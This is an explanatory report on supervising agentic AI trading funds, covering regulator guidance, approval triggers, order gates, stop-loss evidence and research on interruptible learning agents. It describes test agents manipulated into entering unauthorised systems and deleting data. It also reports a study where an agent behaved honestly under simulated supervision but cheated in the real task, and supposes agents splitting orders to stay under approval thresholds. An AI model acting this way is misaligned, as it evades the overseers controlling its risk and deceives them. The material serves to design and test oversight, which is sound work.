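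Lumenai Investments, a Connecticut firm, announced in April 2026 that it would start a fund around 1 June with AI agents "serving as decision-makers". *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (Lumenai Investments, 2026) describes agents that would continuously find, evaluate and "risk-manage" investment ideas. People would concentrate on governance, risk supervision and strategy, and keep ultimate responsibility for oversight. The fund had no trading history when the firm announced this plan.

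An agent that manages the risk of its own ideas, for example by buying less of a volatile share, is doing what any good trader does, and that work belongs to the first line of defence. Risk supervision belongs to the second line only if the supervisors can refuse exposure that the agents propose. Lumenai says the agents work within "predefined objectives and constraints" but does not explain whether software outside the agents enforces those constraints.

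This fund plans to buy some shares and sell others short so that its results depend little on the overall market. A cap on net exposure alone would barely restrain it, so its supervisors would also need a cap on gross exposure.

### What the firms have not disclosed

| | Bridgewater's AIA strategy | Poesis | Lumenai |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Generates the investment logic | Researches and proposes trades | Makes decisions and risk-manages ideas |
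| What people do | Help with risk management and execution | Set the risk framework and approve every trade | Govern the fund and supervise risk |
| Who can cut exposure | Not stated | The investment team | Unnamed risk staff, presumably |
| Whom that person reports to | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Whether anyone has used this power | Not stated | Not stated | No trading history when announced |

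These gaps matter more than differences in how much work the AI does. Credit Suisse's independent risk staff had the authority to refuse exceptions but approved one after another. An investor would therefore learn little from hearing that "people supervise risk", and more from knowing who can lower the cap without the portfolio manager's consent, when that person last did so, and who can dismiss them.

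A firm could answer the last question without revealing its trades. For example, it could report that its risk officer cut the fund's exposure twice in a year, by 20% and 35%, and that both cuts took effect within a day. A report of no cuts would be harder to interpret, since the fund might not have needed any or the officer might have failed to object when it did.

### The Financial Stability Board

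The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators from major economies. In October 2026 it published 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risk, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

The final version is stricter about agents than the June draft. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and higher-risk uses need more intensive oversight. The Greek technology site Infocom adds that the right amount of oversight depends on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is.

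If a firm tells an agent to ask before making any trade over $1 million, the trigger works only if the agent notices that a trade qualifies and then obeys. A case in the FSB's report suggests that such an instruction may not be enough. During tests at a large life insurer, people manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A trading firm can instead put the trigger in its order gate, so that a $1.2 million order waits for a person even if the agent never asks.

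The FSB also dropped advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for a risk veto because banks restrain human traders partly through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. Those incentives don't apply to an agent, so banks have to rely more on enforced limits.

An agent's abilities can also change when it gets new tools or instructions, as the FSB notes in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). It therefore makes sense to require approval before adding a tool. If staff connect a share-trading agent to an options market, for example, its old limits may not cover the new risks.

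The June draft contains more practical detail. In it, the FSB defines meaningful oversight as giving people enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It describes several arrangements that firms can combine:

- A person approves every decision, which suits work where accuracy matters more than speed.
- A person steps in periodically or when something looks wrong.
- A person decides how much freedom the AI has and sets its boundaries, an arrangement the FSB associates with highly autonomous systems such as agents.
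- AI tools watch for problems and alert people, who stay in control.

A risk veto is closest to setting the boundaries. The draft also uses "kill switch" more broadly than trading rules do. The term covers constraining an AI or gradually returning its work to people, as well as shutting it down, so it would include a clamp.

Some of the draft's advice would make a veto more independent. It recommends that different staff build an AI system and monitor it after launch, and that firms reward people for the quality of their oversight. If a firm cannot fully explain how a system reaches its decisions, it can compensate with stricter limits and closer human scrutiny. For example, a risk officer could set a lower cap on a strategy that nobody can explain than on one whose reasoning staff can check.

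### Singapore, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve

Singapore's approach focuses on the moment an agent acts. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, joined banks and technology firms in publishing a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework, so it is a proposal, not a new rule.

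SAFR sets out how firms can authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record decisions before the actions take effect. It covers agents that submit trading orders, according to Fintech News Singapore. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* contrasts this approach with the older habit of supervising the AI model itself. A firm that checks each order can catch one that is too large for the account, which it could not do by reviewing the model months earlier.

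An order gate could apply the idea by sorting orders into three groups. With a $7.5 million cap and $7 million already at risk, it might accept a $0.2 million purchase, hold a $0.4 million purchase for a person and reject a $1 million purchase. The record should include accepted orders, since a reviewer may later decide that some should have gone to a person.

In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) went further in questioning human approval. She said that expecting people to check everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic" and that firms may need more sophisticated governance. She was speaking about shopping and payments as well as trading. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research for now, but that this could change quickly.

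The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on faulty models, excludes agentic AI. Rule 15c3-5 still requires American brokers to limit the orders that agents send through them.

These supervisors disagree less than they might seem to. The FSB wants approval at chosen trigger points, SAFR provides a way to apply such triggers, and Breeden objects only to requiring approval of everything. Poesis does require that, but its agents propose few enough trades for ten people to read. In practice, a firm has to decide which of its agent's trades need a person's approval, which need only a limit set in advance, and which can go ahead unless an alert brings someone in.

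### How often the agent trades

A person has to approve every order, so the total time spent on approval depends mainly on how often the agent trades. The figures below assume five minutes of review per order.

| Agent | Orders | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 90 shares for three years each | 60 a year | 5 hours a year |
| Adjusts its portfolio every evening | 20 a day | 1 hour 40 minutes a day |
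| Trades throughout the day | 500 a day | About 42 hours a day |

The last agent would need about six full-time reviewers. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, gives an example from outside trading in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the AI model's usage. MongoDB sells software to companies that build AI agents, so it benefits if they automate more, but the number of reviewers needed for a busy trading agent also suggests that human oversight is expensive.

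Delay also matters, especially for short-term trades. If an agent expects a share to gain 30% over three years, it can wait a day, pay 1% more and still keep most of the expected profit. If it expects to make 0.2% within an hour, waiting thirty minutes may eliminate the profit.

A reviewer who approves almost everything may have stopped paying attention. The FSB's draft recommends investigating such patterns, but they can take a long time to detect. Suppose 3% of an agent's proposals are bad enough for a careful reviewer to reject. The chance that 30 proposals in a row contain no bad ones is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, so 30 straight approvals are weak evidence of inattention. For 100 proposals the chance is about 5%, so 100 straight approvals would be a reason to investigate. At 60 proposals a year, a firm would need 20 months to collect 100. It could test the reviewer sooner by occasionally inserting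 a flawed proposal, as long as the order gate could not send it to the market.

Preset limits are the only control that can cover every order from the busiest agents. They work badly if nobody updates them when conditions change, so each limit needs a review date.

Pan asked a senior banker whether a bank could revise an agent's mandate immediately when conditions shift. The banker called this a difficult question that needed more study. Lowering a cap is much easier than revising a mandate, which requires someone to rewrite the agent's instructions and test how it responds. To lower a cap, the officer changes one number in the order gate, and the agent's instructions can stay the same.

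### How large the trade is and whether anyone can undo it

An agent that trades constantly may still make a few decisions that deserve a person's attention. The FSB's draft suggests requiring approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. A trading firm needs to apply such a threshold to the whole position, because an agent could otherwise build a large position from orders that each fall below it.

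A fixed dollar threshold also doesn't account for how hard a position is to sell. A firm that limits its sales to 10% of daily trading could sell a $2 million position in about an hour and a half if investors trade $100 million of the share a day, but would need 20 trading days if they trade only $1 million a day. A better trigger would require approval for any position that would take more than, say, two days to sell.

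Some actions can't be undone. Once an agent has sent money to a stranger, as Lobstar Wilde did, the owner can't reverse the transfer with another trade. Selling an option with no maximum loss is similar, because the price of getting out can rise faster than anyone can act. A firm should block these actions or require approval each time, even when they are small.

Pan recommends judging each human check by the money at risk, the effect on customers, how uncertain the decision is and whether someone can reverse it. He also argues that banks need evidence of where checks catch serious problems and where they only add delay. A trading firm could collect this evidence by recording what the reviewer changed and comparing the results with the agent's original proposals.

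### When an alert is enough

Alerts take the least staff time, because a person gets involved only when something looks wrong. They suit slow problems that the firm can reverse cheaply, but not fast failures like Knight Capital's.

Too many alerts can be as bad as none. JPMorgan's investment office breached its limits and warning levels about four times per trading day in early 2012, and its staff learned to explain the breaches away. A firm can reduce the number of alerts by sending one only when the officer has a decision to make. A $5,000 loss in a $10 million account does not require a decision, but a third day of unusually large losses might.

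The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an alert. Suppose an account with a $15 million cap loses 5%, and the risk officer gets an alert at 3 a.m. If the agent keeps trading as before, the officer's silence has the same effect as approval. The order gate could instead lower the cap to $10 million after thirty minutes without a reply. This would protect the account even if the officer was asleep, though a false alarm would cause some unnecessary sales.

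The FSB's draft allows machines to do most of the active monitoring of AI agents, though firms and individuals remain accountable. A monitor built on the same model as the trading agent might miss the same errors and accept the same bad arguments. One precaution is to let the monitor lower a cap but never raise it, so that its mistakes can reduce profits but can't put more money at risk.

Most firms would need a combination of controls:

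| What the agent does | Suitable main control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buys large companies' shares and holds them for years | Approval of each trade | Few orders, and delay costs little |
| Trades easily sold shares every day | Preset caps, with approval for unusually large positions | Most single mistakes are small and reversible |
| Sends hundreds or thousands of orders a day | Preset caps and automatic stops | Nobody can read every order in time |
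| Builds a position that would take weeks to sell | Approval before the position grows | Reducing it later would be slow and costly |
| Sends money away or takes on unlimited losses | A ban, or approval every time | The firm may be unable to reverse the damage |
| Gradually changes its strategy | An alert to the risk officer | There is time to investigate |

A total exposure cap belongs in every row, because neither approvals of single trades nor alerts limit the total at risk.

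### Limits for a whole market

A firm can control its own agents well and still suffer when other firms' agents make the same trade. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB warned in its June draft that relying on a few AI providers and on shared models and data could lead firms to behave similarly in a downturn. Breeden raised the same concern about trading agents that respond in the same way to the same events.

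Independent risk officers could unintentionally add to the problem. Suppose twenty funds each hold $10 million of a share that trades $50 million a day, and each fund's officer decides to halve the position. Each officer sees a $5 million sale that should take one day at 10% of normal trading. Together the funds want to sell $100 million, twice the share's normal daily trading.

Breeden raised, as a question for research, whether markets might need guardrails similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, or kill switches that limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a crash. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents' design could make them herd.

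A market-wide halt would give people time to find the fault and might attract buyers who were waiting for prices to settle. It would also prevent anyone who needed to sell from doing so, and the twenty funds would still have $100 million of shares to sell when trading resumed. Smaller positions would leave less to sell, but each fund would have to choose its limit without knowing what the other nineteen held. A supervisor that collected position data from all twenty could see the total and warn the funds before they all tried to sell.

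## Whether cutting exposure improves results, and what the agent learns from it

An order gate that enforces a cap perfectly can still leave the owner poorer, because the positions it removed might have made money. The closest research is on stop-loss rules, which sell an investment after it has lost a set amount and buy it back later. Some investment firms, such as Research Affiliates, apply these rules to whole trading strategies as well as single investments. A risk officer who cuts an agent's exposure after two bad weeks does something similar by hand.

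### What a stop-loss costs on average

Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, compare the average return of a strategy with and without such a rule. Their rule moves all the money into a safe asset once the strategy has lost more than a set amount over a recent window. It moves the money back after a single period with a good enough return. They call the difference in average return the stopping premium:

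stopping premium = share of time out × (safe return − strategy's average return while out)

A positive premium means the rule made money.

Suppose the strategy's returns are independent, so that past returns don't help predict the next one. A loss is then no reason to expect another, and the owner who sells gives up the strategy's usual risk premium, which is its average return above the safe asset. The formula becomes:

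stopping premium = −(share of time out × risk premium)

If the rule keeps the money out of the strategy 20% of the time and the risk premium is 5% a year, the rule costs 1% a year. Halving exposure for the same length of time costs 0.5%. If each move also costs 0.2% of the money in trading costs, three exits and three re-entries a year add another 1.2%.

With independent returns, a permanently lower cap is also better than one that moves up and down. If the strategy's volatility is 20% a year, the rule above reduces it to about 18%. An owner who kept 80% of the money in the strategy all year would give up the same 1% of return, but volatility would fall to 16%.

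All of this assumes the strategy beats the safe asset on average, which nobody knows about a new agent. If the agent earns 5% a year less than cash, holding cash 20% of the time gains 1% a year. Many agents may be in this position. Mint's *Is AI good at stock-market timing?* describes a 20-year historical test in which strategies based on language models mostly failed to beat buying and holding. They were too cautious in rising markets and traded too aggressively in falling ones. For such an agent, a cut at the start of a downturn would help, but a cap left in place during the recovery would worsen its excessive caution.

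### When losses tend to continue

The stopping premium can turn positive if returns are persistent, meaning that a bad period makes another bad period more likely. Kaminski and Lo measure persistence as the correlation between one period's return and the next. They show that, for reasonable settings of the rule, each period out of the strategy gains approximately this much or more:

gain per period out = persistence × volatility − risk premium

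The rule therefore pays if persistence is at least as large as the strategy's Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return for risk, calculated here as the risk premium divided by volatility. All figures must cover the same length of time. A strategy with a 5% annual premium and 20% annual volatility has a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.07. If its monthly persistence is 0.1, each month out of the strategy gains about 0.16%. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs monthly persistence of 0.29, so an officer needs stronger evidence to cut a good agent than a mediocre one.

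If losses tend to reverse, cutting exposure after a loss costs even more than it does when returns are independent, because the sale may come right before the rebound, as Advisor Perspectives (2025) points out. An agent that buys shares after they fall, as some of AllPath's strategies did, depends on these rebounds.

Kaminski and Lo also analyse a strategy that switches between a good state and a bad one, which is closer to the problem of a faulty agent. Suppose an agent earns 10% a year more than cash when it works properly and 30% less than cash when its data feed is broken. Cutting its exposure to zero breaks even if the agent is broken for this share of the time it spends out of the market:

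10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

The officer can therefore be wrong about three-quarters of the cuts without lowering the average return. But if the feed is broken only 5% of the time, random cuts would be right only about 5% of the time, far short of the 25% needed, so the officer needs evidence of a fault. The officer can get that evidence by checking the agent's data and records, without forecasting the market.

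Kaminski and Lo tested their rule on US share index futures from January 1993 to November 2011, switching into Treasury note futures after losses. Rules based on a few days or weeks of returns mostly lowered the average return, but some based on months or longer raised it. One monthly version raised the annual return by 1.5 percentage points and lowered volatility by 5 points.

These gains may overstate what a clamp would achieve. The rule moved money into bonds, which tended to rise when shares fell, whereas a clamp usually leaves the money in cash. The analysis also left out trading costs. The best of many versions will also look good partly by luck. In the same data, persistence was positive in some periods and negative in others, so an officer could not count on a rule that had worked before.

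### Average return and the risk of ruin

A cut in exposure that lowers the average return may still be worthwhile if it prevents a loss the owner can't afford. Dai (2021) found that stop-loss rules in the US stock market earned less on average than an optimally balanced benchmark but reduced overall risk and the risk of large losses, especially in falling markets.

*Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk*, an overview from ACFR, a finance research centre at Auckland University of Technology, covers rules that sell after a set fall from a recent high. Rules triggered by small falls led to more trading, much of it in falling markets, when costs are higher. Rules triggered only by a fall of 10% to 20% still reduced the risk of large losses after costs.

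Ruin is a loss so large that the account can't continue. It can happen well before the money runs out. Suppose an agent has an equal chance each month of gaining 12% or losing 10%, and the owner will close the account once it is down 40%.

| Exposure | Average monthly return | Losses in a row that close the account | Chance of starting with such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1% | 5 | 1 in 32 |
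| Full, then halved after three straight losses | 1%, then 0.5% | 7 | 1 in 128 |
| Half throughout | 0.5% | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |

The table covers only an unbroken run of losses from the start, so the total risk of ruin is higher than each row shows. But halving exposure makes ruin from such a run 32 times less likely, while also halving the average return.

Cutting after the losses also slows the recovery. After three bad months the account is down 27%. At full exposure it needs three good months to get back to its starting value, and at half exposure it needs six. A firm with fifty small agents might let one fail rather than cut its exposure. Someone with most of their savings in one account has much more reason to accept the slower recovery.

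### Investors who steered an AI adviser

Cases where owners changed their agents' decisions would give better evidence on human intervention. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises one study of such cases, published in May 2026 by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman. They obtained records from an SEC-registered investment adviser whose customers built portfolios by chatting with an AI tool based on ChatGPT models. The data cover 3,141 conversations and 4,535 recommended portfolios from February to June 2024.

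Moss, Wegner and Zechman compared how much customers intervened with how the AI's recommended portfolios performed over the next week, quarter and two quarters. Over two quarters, each extra customer message was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio, and naming a particular share with a 9.5% lower ratio. Returns were no lower, but risk was higher. Customers steered the AI towards fewer shares and towards shares that had recently risen. The last portfolio in a long conversation did worse than the first.

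Customers also chose badly among the finished portfolios. The roughly 10% they invested in had lower Sharpe ratios than the rest. Financially experienced customers chose no better, although naming a share did not hurt their results.

The study can't show that the messages caused the extra risk. Customers who wanted a risky portfolio may have written more to get one, and may have been satisfied with the result. The study also covers one adviser and a few months of recommendations from models that are now old.

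The AI's original choices were also an imperfect standard. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) found that the concentrated portfolios language models tend to recommend did not earn significantly more than comparable shares. People can also benefit from AI while keeping the final decision. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied investors who began using an AI assistant but still made their own trades. They moved 7.6 percentage points more of their investment from individual shares into index funds, which reduced the annual return they lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points.

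A risk veto differs from steering because the officer can't add a favourite share or enlarge a position. If the officer shrinks every position by the same factor, as in the scaling formula, the return above cash and the volatility fall by that factor too. A portfolio that earns 6% more than cash with 12% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. At half size it earns 3% more than cash with 6% volatility, and the ratio is still 0.5. Such a cut can't cause the main harm that Moss, Wegner and Zechman found, which was extra risk with no extra return.

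An officer can still make a similar timing mistake. Customers in the study chased shares that had recently risen, and an officer might raise the cap after good months and lower it after bad ones. If the agent's losses tend to reverse, the account will then be large before the falls and small before the recoveries. Vetoing individual positions also carries some of the dangers of steering, since blocking half of the agent's shares leaves a more concentrated portfolio.

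### Scoring a veto with a shadow book

To learn whether a cut helped, a firm can compare the account with a shadow book, the simulated record of what the agent would have held without the clamp. *Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* used a similar method to assess automated investing, comparing real brokerage accounts from 2003 to 2012 with simulated automated investors. AllPath's shadow account copies the owner's real holdings, so it is not a shadow book in this sense.

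The firm first needs to know what the agent would have chosen without the cap. An agent that has been told about its cap plans around it, so its requests may no longer show this. The firm could ask the agent for two portfolios each evening, one within the cap and one without it. It could also run a second copy of the agent on a simulated account and never tell that copy about the cap. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so several copies would be more reliable than one.

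Suppose an agent holds $10 million of shares and the officer caps the holding at $5 million for six months. To keep the arithmetic simple, the capped and uncapped accounts hold the same mix of shares and are reset to their starting sizes at the beginning of each month. The table leaves out trading costs.

| Month | Return on the shares | Shadow book ($10m) | Actual account ($5m) | Effect of the cap |
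|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6% | −$0.60m | −$0.30m | +$0.30m |
| 2 | +4% | +$0.40m | +$0.20m | −$0.20m |
| 3 | +3% | +$0.30m | +$0.15m | −$0.15m |
| 4 | −2% | −$0.20m | −$0.10m | +$0.10m |
| 5 | +5% | +$0.50m | +$0.25m | −$0.25m |
| 6 | +2% | +$0.20m | +$0.10m | −$0.10m |
| Total | | +$0.60m | +$0.30m | −$0.30m |

After one month the officer appears to have saved $0.3 million. After six months the cap appears to have cost $0.3 million.

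Trading costs change the result again. Suppose the real account paid $0.06 million in fees and slippage over the six months, leaving a profit of $0.24 million. If the shadow book assumes every order filled at the quoted price with no fees, the cap seems to have cost $0.36 million. But the larger account would have placed orders twice as big and probably got worse prices. If its trading would have cost $0.18 million, its profit would have been $0.42 million, and the cap cost only $0.18 million, half the shadow book's estimate.

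The cap also freed $5 million of cash, which earned $0.10 million over the six months at 4% annual interest, reducing the cap's net cost to $0.08 million. The owner can then decide whether halving the first month's $0.6 million loss was worth that cost.

A shadow book can also overstate the unclamped agent's results. It may count orders that the real market could not have filled, and it has no owner to withdraw money or lender to demand repayment. If the simulated account falls by 45% and then recovers, the recovery should not count if the real owner would have closed the account at a 40% loss. The firm should write down this closing rule before it starts the shadow book, when nobody knows which side the rule will favour.

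Even an accurate shadow book can't separate good timing from taking less risk, because any cap reduces losses in a falling market. If an officer halves exposure for six months of the year, the account's average exposure is 75% of the full level. The firm can compare the real account with a simulated one that stays at 75% all year. If the real account does better, the timing of the cut helped.

### Why one avoided loss proves little

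Luck alone can make an officer who cuts exposure just before a 6% loss look skilled. Suppose the agent's shares gain 0.5% in an average month, with volatility of 4% a month. About 45% of months will then end in a loss, so an officer who cut exposure in random months would look right about that often.

Now suppose the officer does have some skill, and each one-month cut avoids an average loss of 1% on the positions it removes. The firm wants that average to be twice as large as its statistical uncertainty, a common standard for ruling out luck. The number of cuts it needs is:

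(2 × 4% ÷ 1%)² = 64

At four cuts a year, collecting that evidence would take 16 years. A firm with twenty agents would collect records faster, but agents that hold similar shares tend to lose money together, so twenty cuts in the same week provide much less information than twenty separate ones. For the same reason, a shadow book could not have shown whether AllPath's two vetoes were wise.

Firms also need to judge an officer by evidence that doesn't depend on the next month's prices, because whether a cut made money doesn't by itself show whether it was a good decision. If the officer cut exposure because the data feed looked wrong, staff can check whether it was wrong. They can also check whether the officer acted on the information available and lifted the cap when the written conditions were met.

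### How interruptions can mislead a learning agent

The agent may also learn from results that human intervention has limited. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error to choose actions that earn higher rewards. An agent trained this way on its own profits could learn to rate some of its best trades as poor because a person often cuts them short.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. With these interruptions, working outside earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to prefer working indoors, even though the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

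*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says in its account of earlier work that designers can make any agent interruptible, but that doing so may change what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Such an agent has no learned reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

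If a person stopped the robot every time it went outside, it could never learn what working outside was worth, so their definition requires some interruptions to fail at random early in training. The chance that an interruption takes effect then rises towards 100% over time. A trading firm would not want its clamp to fail at random with real money, but it could allow this in a simulation.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

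Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the long-term value of each action in each situation. After every step, both update their estimate using the reward just received plus the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action available, even if the agent took a different one.
- Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually took, including one that a person forced on it.

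Suppose a trading agent can buy share A or share B. A is worth 10 if the agent holds it the next day and 2 if the officer forces a sale, which happens half the time. B is worth 8, and the officer never forces its sale. Q-learning values buying A at 10, so it learns to buy A. Sarsa values buying A at 6, the average of 10 and 2, so it learns to buy B.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it tries every action in every situation infinitely often and meets some other standard conditions. They also proved that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, so that it updates its estimate using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person forced. They were unsure whether all learning methods could be fixed so easily, including policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly to earn more reward.

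### When the agent gets less than it asked for

A clamp lets the agent act but changes the size of the action. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study cases like this, where the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. They found that Q-learning ignores the changes, while methods that search directly for the behaviour with the highest total reward learn to work around them.

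In one of their experiments, a supervisor ran a simulation of the agent before letting it do a real task, and stopped the agent if it cheated in the simulation. An agent trained with Q-learning kept trying to cheat in both places, and the supervisor kept catching it. An agent trained with an evolution strategy, a method that tries variations of an agent's behaviour and keeps those that earn more, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in the real task. The same thing happened in all 100 training runs.

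Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learning agent is arguably preferable, even though it earns less, because its failures reveal the flaw in its rewards. A trading agent that keeps requesting $15 million under a $7.5 million cap is similarly useful to the officer. The gate blocks the excess, and the requests show what the agent would do if someone lifted the cap. If the agent learned to make modest requests until the cap was lifted, the officer would lose that information and the shadow book would be misleading.

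What the firm records affects what the agent learns. Suppose the agent requests $10 million of a share and the gate allows $5 million.

| Amount in the training record | If the share rises 4% | If the share falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $10m, as requested | Looks like a 2% gain | Looks like a 5% loss |
| $5m, as held | Looks like a 4% gain | Looks like a 10% loss |

An agent that learned from the requested amounts would estimate the share to be half as profitable and half as risky as it is. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous, because after the officer lifts the cap, the agent could take a large position that it wrongly rates as safe.

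Recording only what the agent held isn't always right, though. In another experiment, an agent could drink whisky on its way to a goal, which earned a small reward but made its later movements unreliable. Agents trained with the methods that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because those methods ignored every difference between the action the agent chose and the one carried out. A trading agent trained this way would ignore the officer's clamp, as intended, but it might also ignore that orders in thinly traded shares rarely fill in full.

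When the change depends only on the action the agent chose, Langlois and Everitt suggest that the designer decide which changes the agent should treat as part of its environment. A trading firm could record the amount actually held when its own gate cut an order, and the amount requested when the market failed to fill one. The agent would then learn about the market's limits without learning to avoid the officer's limits.

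### Agents that keep notes and revise their rules

These results carry over only partly to agents built on language models. The proofs concern methods that update numerical estimates over an unlimited number of trials, in small environments where the agent can try everything. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed while it trades, so it learns mainly by writing notes that it reads later. If it trades each evening, it makes only a few hundred decisions a year.

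The theory is more relevant when a developer trains the model on trading profits. Developers commonly do this with policy search methods, which Orseau and Armstrong left as an open question. The evolution strategy's behaviour is a reason for caution, although Langlois and Everitt experimented only in very simple simulated worlds and did not test the methods that developers use on language models.

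Notes can have a similar effect without any training. The agent in *AllPath* can save lessons to its memory without a person's approval and use them in later decisions. An agent with this freedom might save a lesson such as "Orders above $1 million wait for approval, so keep each order at $0.9 million." It could write this as an ordinary efficiency tip, without intending to escape control. AllPath's code check looks for planted instructions, so it would probably let this lesson through.

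A cap can also lead the agent to misjudge its own strategies. If a strategy made $0.6 million in the six months before the cap and $0.3 million under it, the agent might conclude that the strategy had stopped working and rewrite its rules. The firm can prevent this by giving the agent the strategy's return per dollar held and marking the periods when a cap was in force. Someone other than the agent's operators should also regularly read any of the agent's lessons that mention limits, approvals or the risk officer.

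A trading agent needs to know its current cap to choose a sensible portfolio. It should plan within that cap without trying to influence future ones. Orseau and Armstrong see a similar problem with interruptions an agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. The agent should prepare for the shutdown to limit the damage, but should not resist it. They suggest that this may require a completely different solution from theirs.

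A firm can test directly for unwanted learning by giving two copies of the agent the same market data, holdings and cap, but including notes about past interventions in only one copy's memory. If that copy more often places orders just below an approval threshold, or delays selling its losing shares when the account is close to the loss that would trigger a cut, it has probably learned from the notes to avoid the officer's interventions. The firm should repeat the test many times, since a language model's answers vary, and run it again after the agent has added new lessons.
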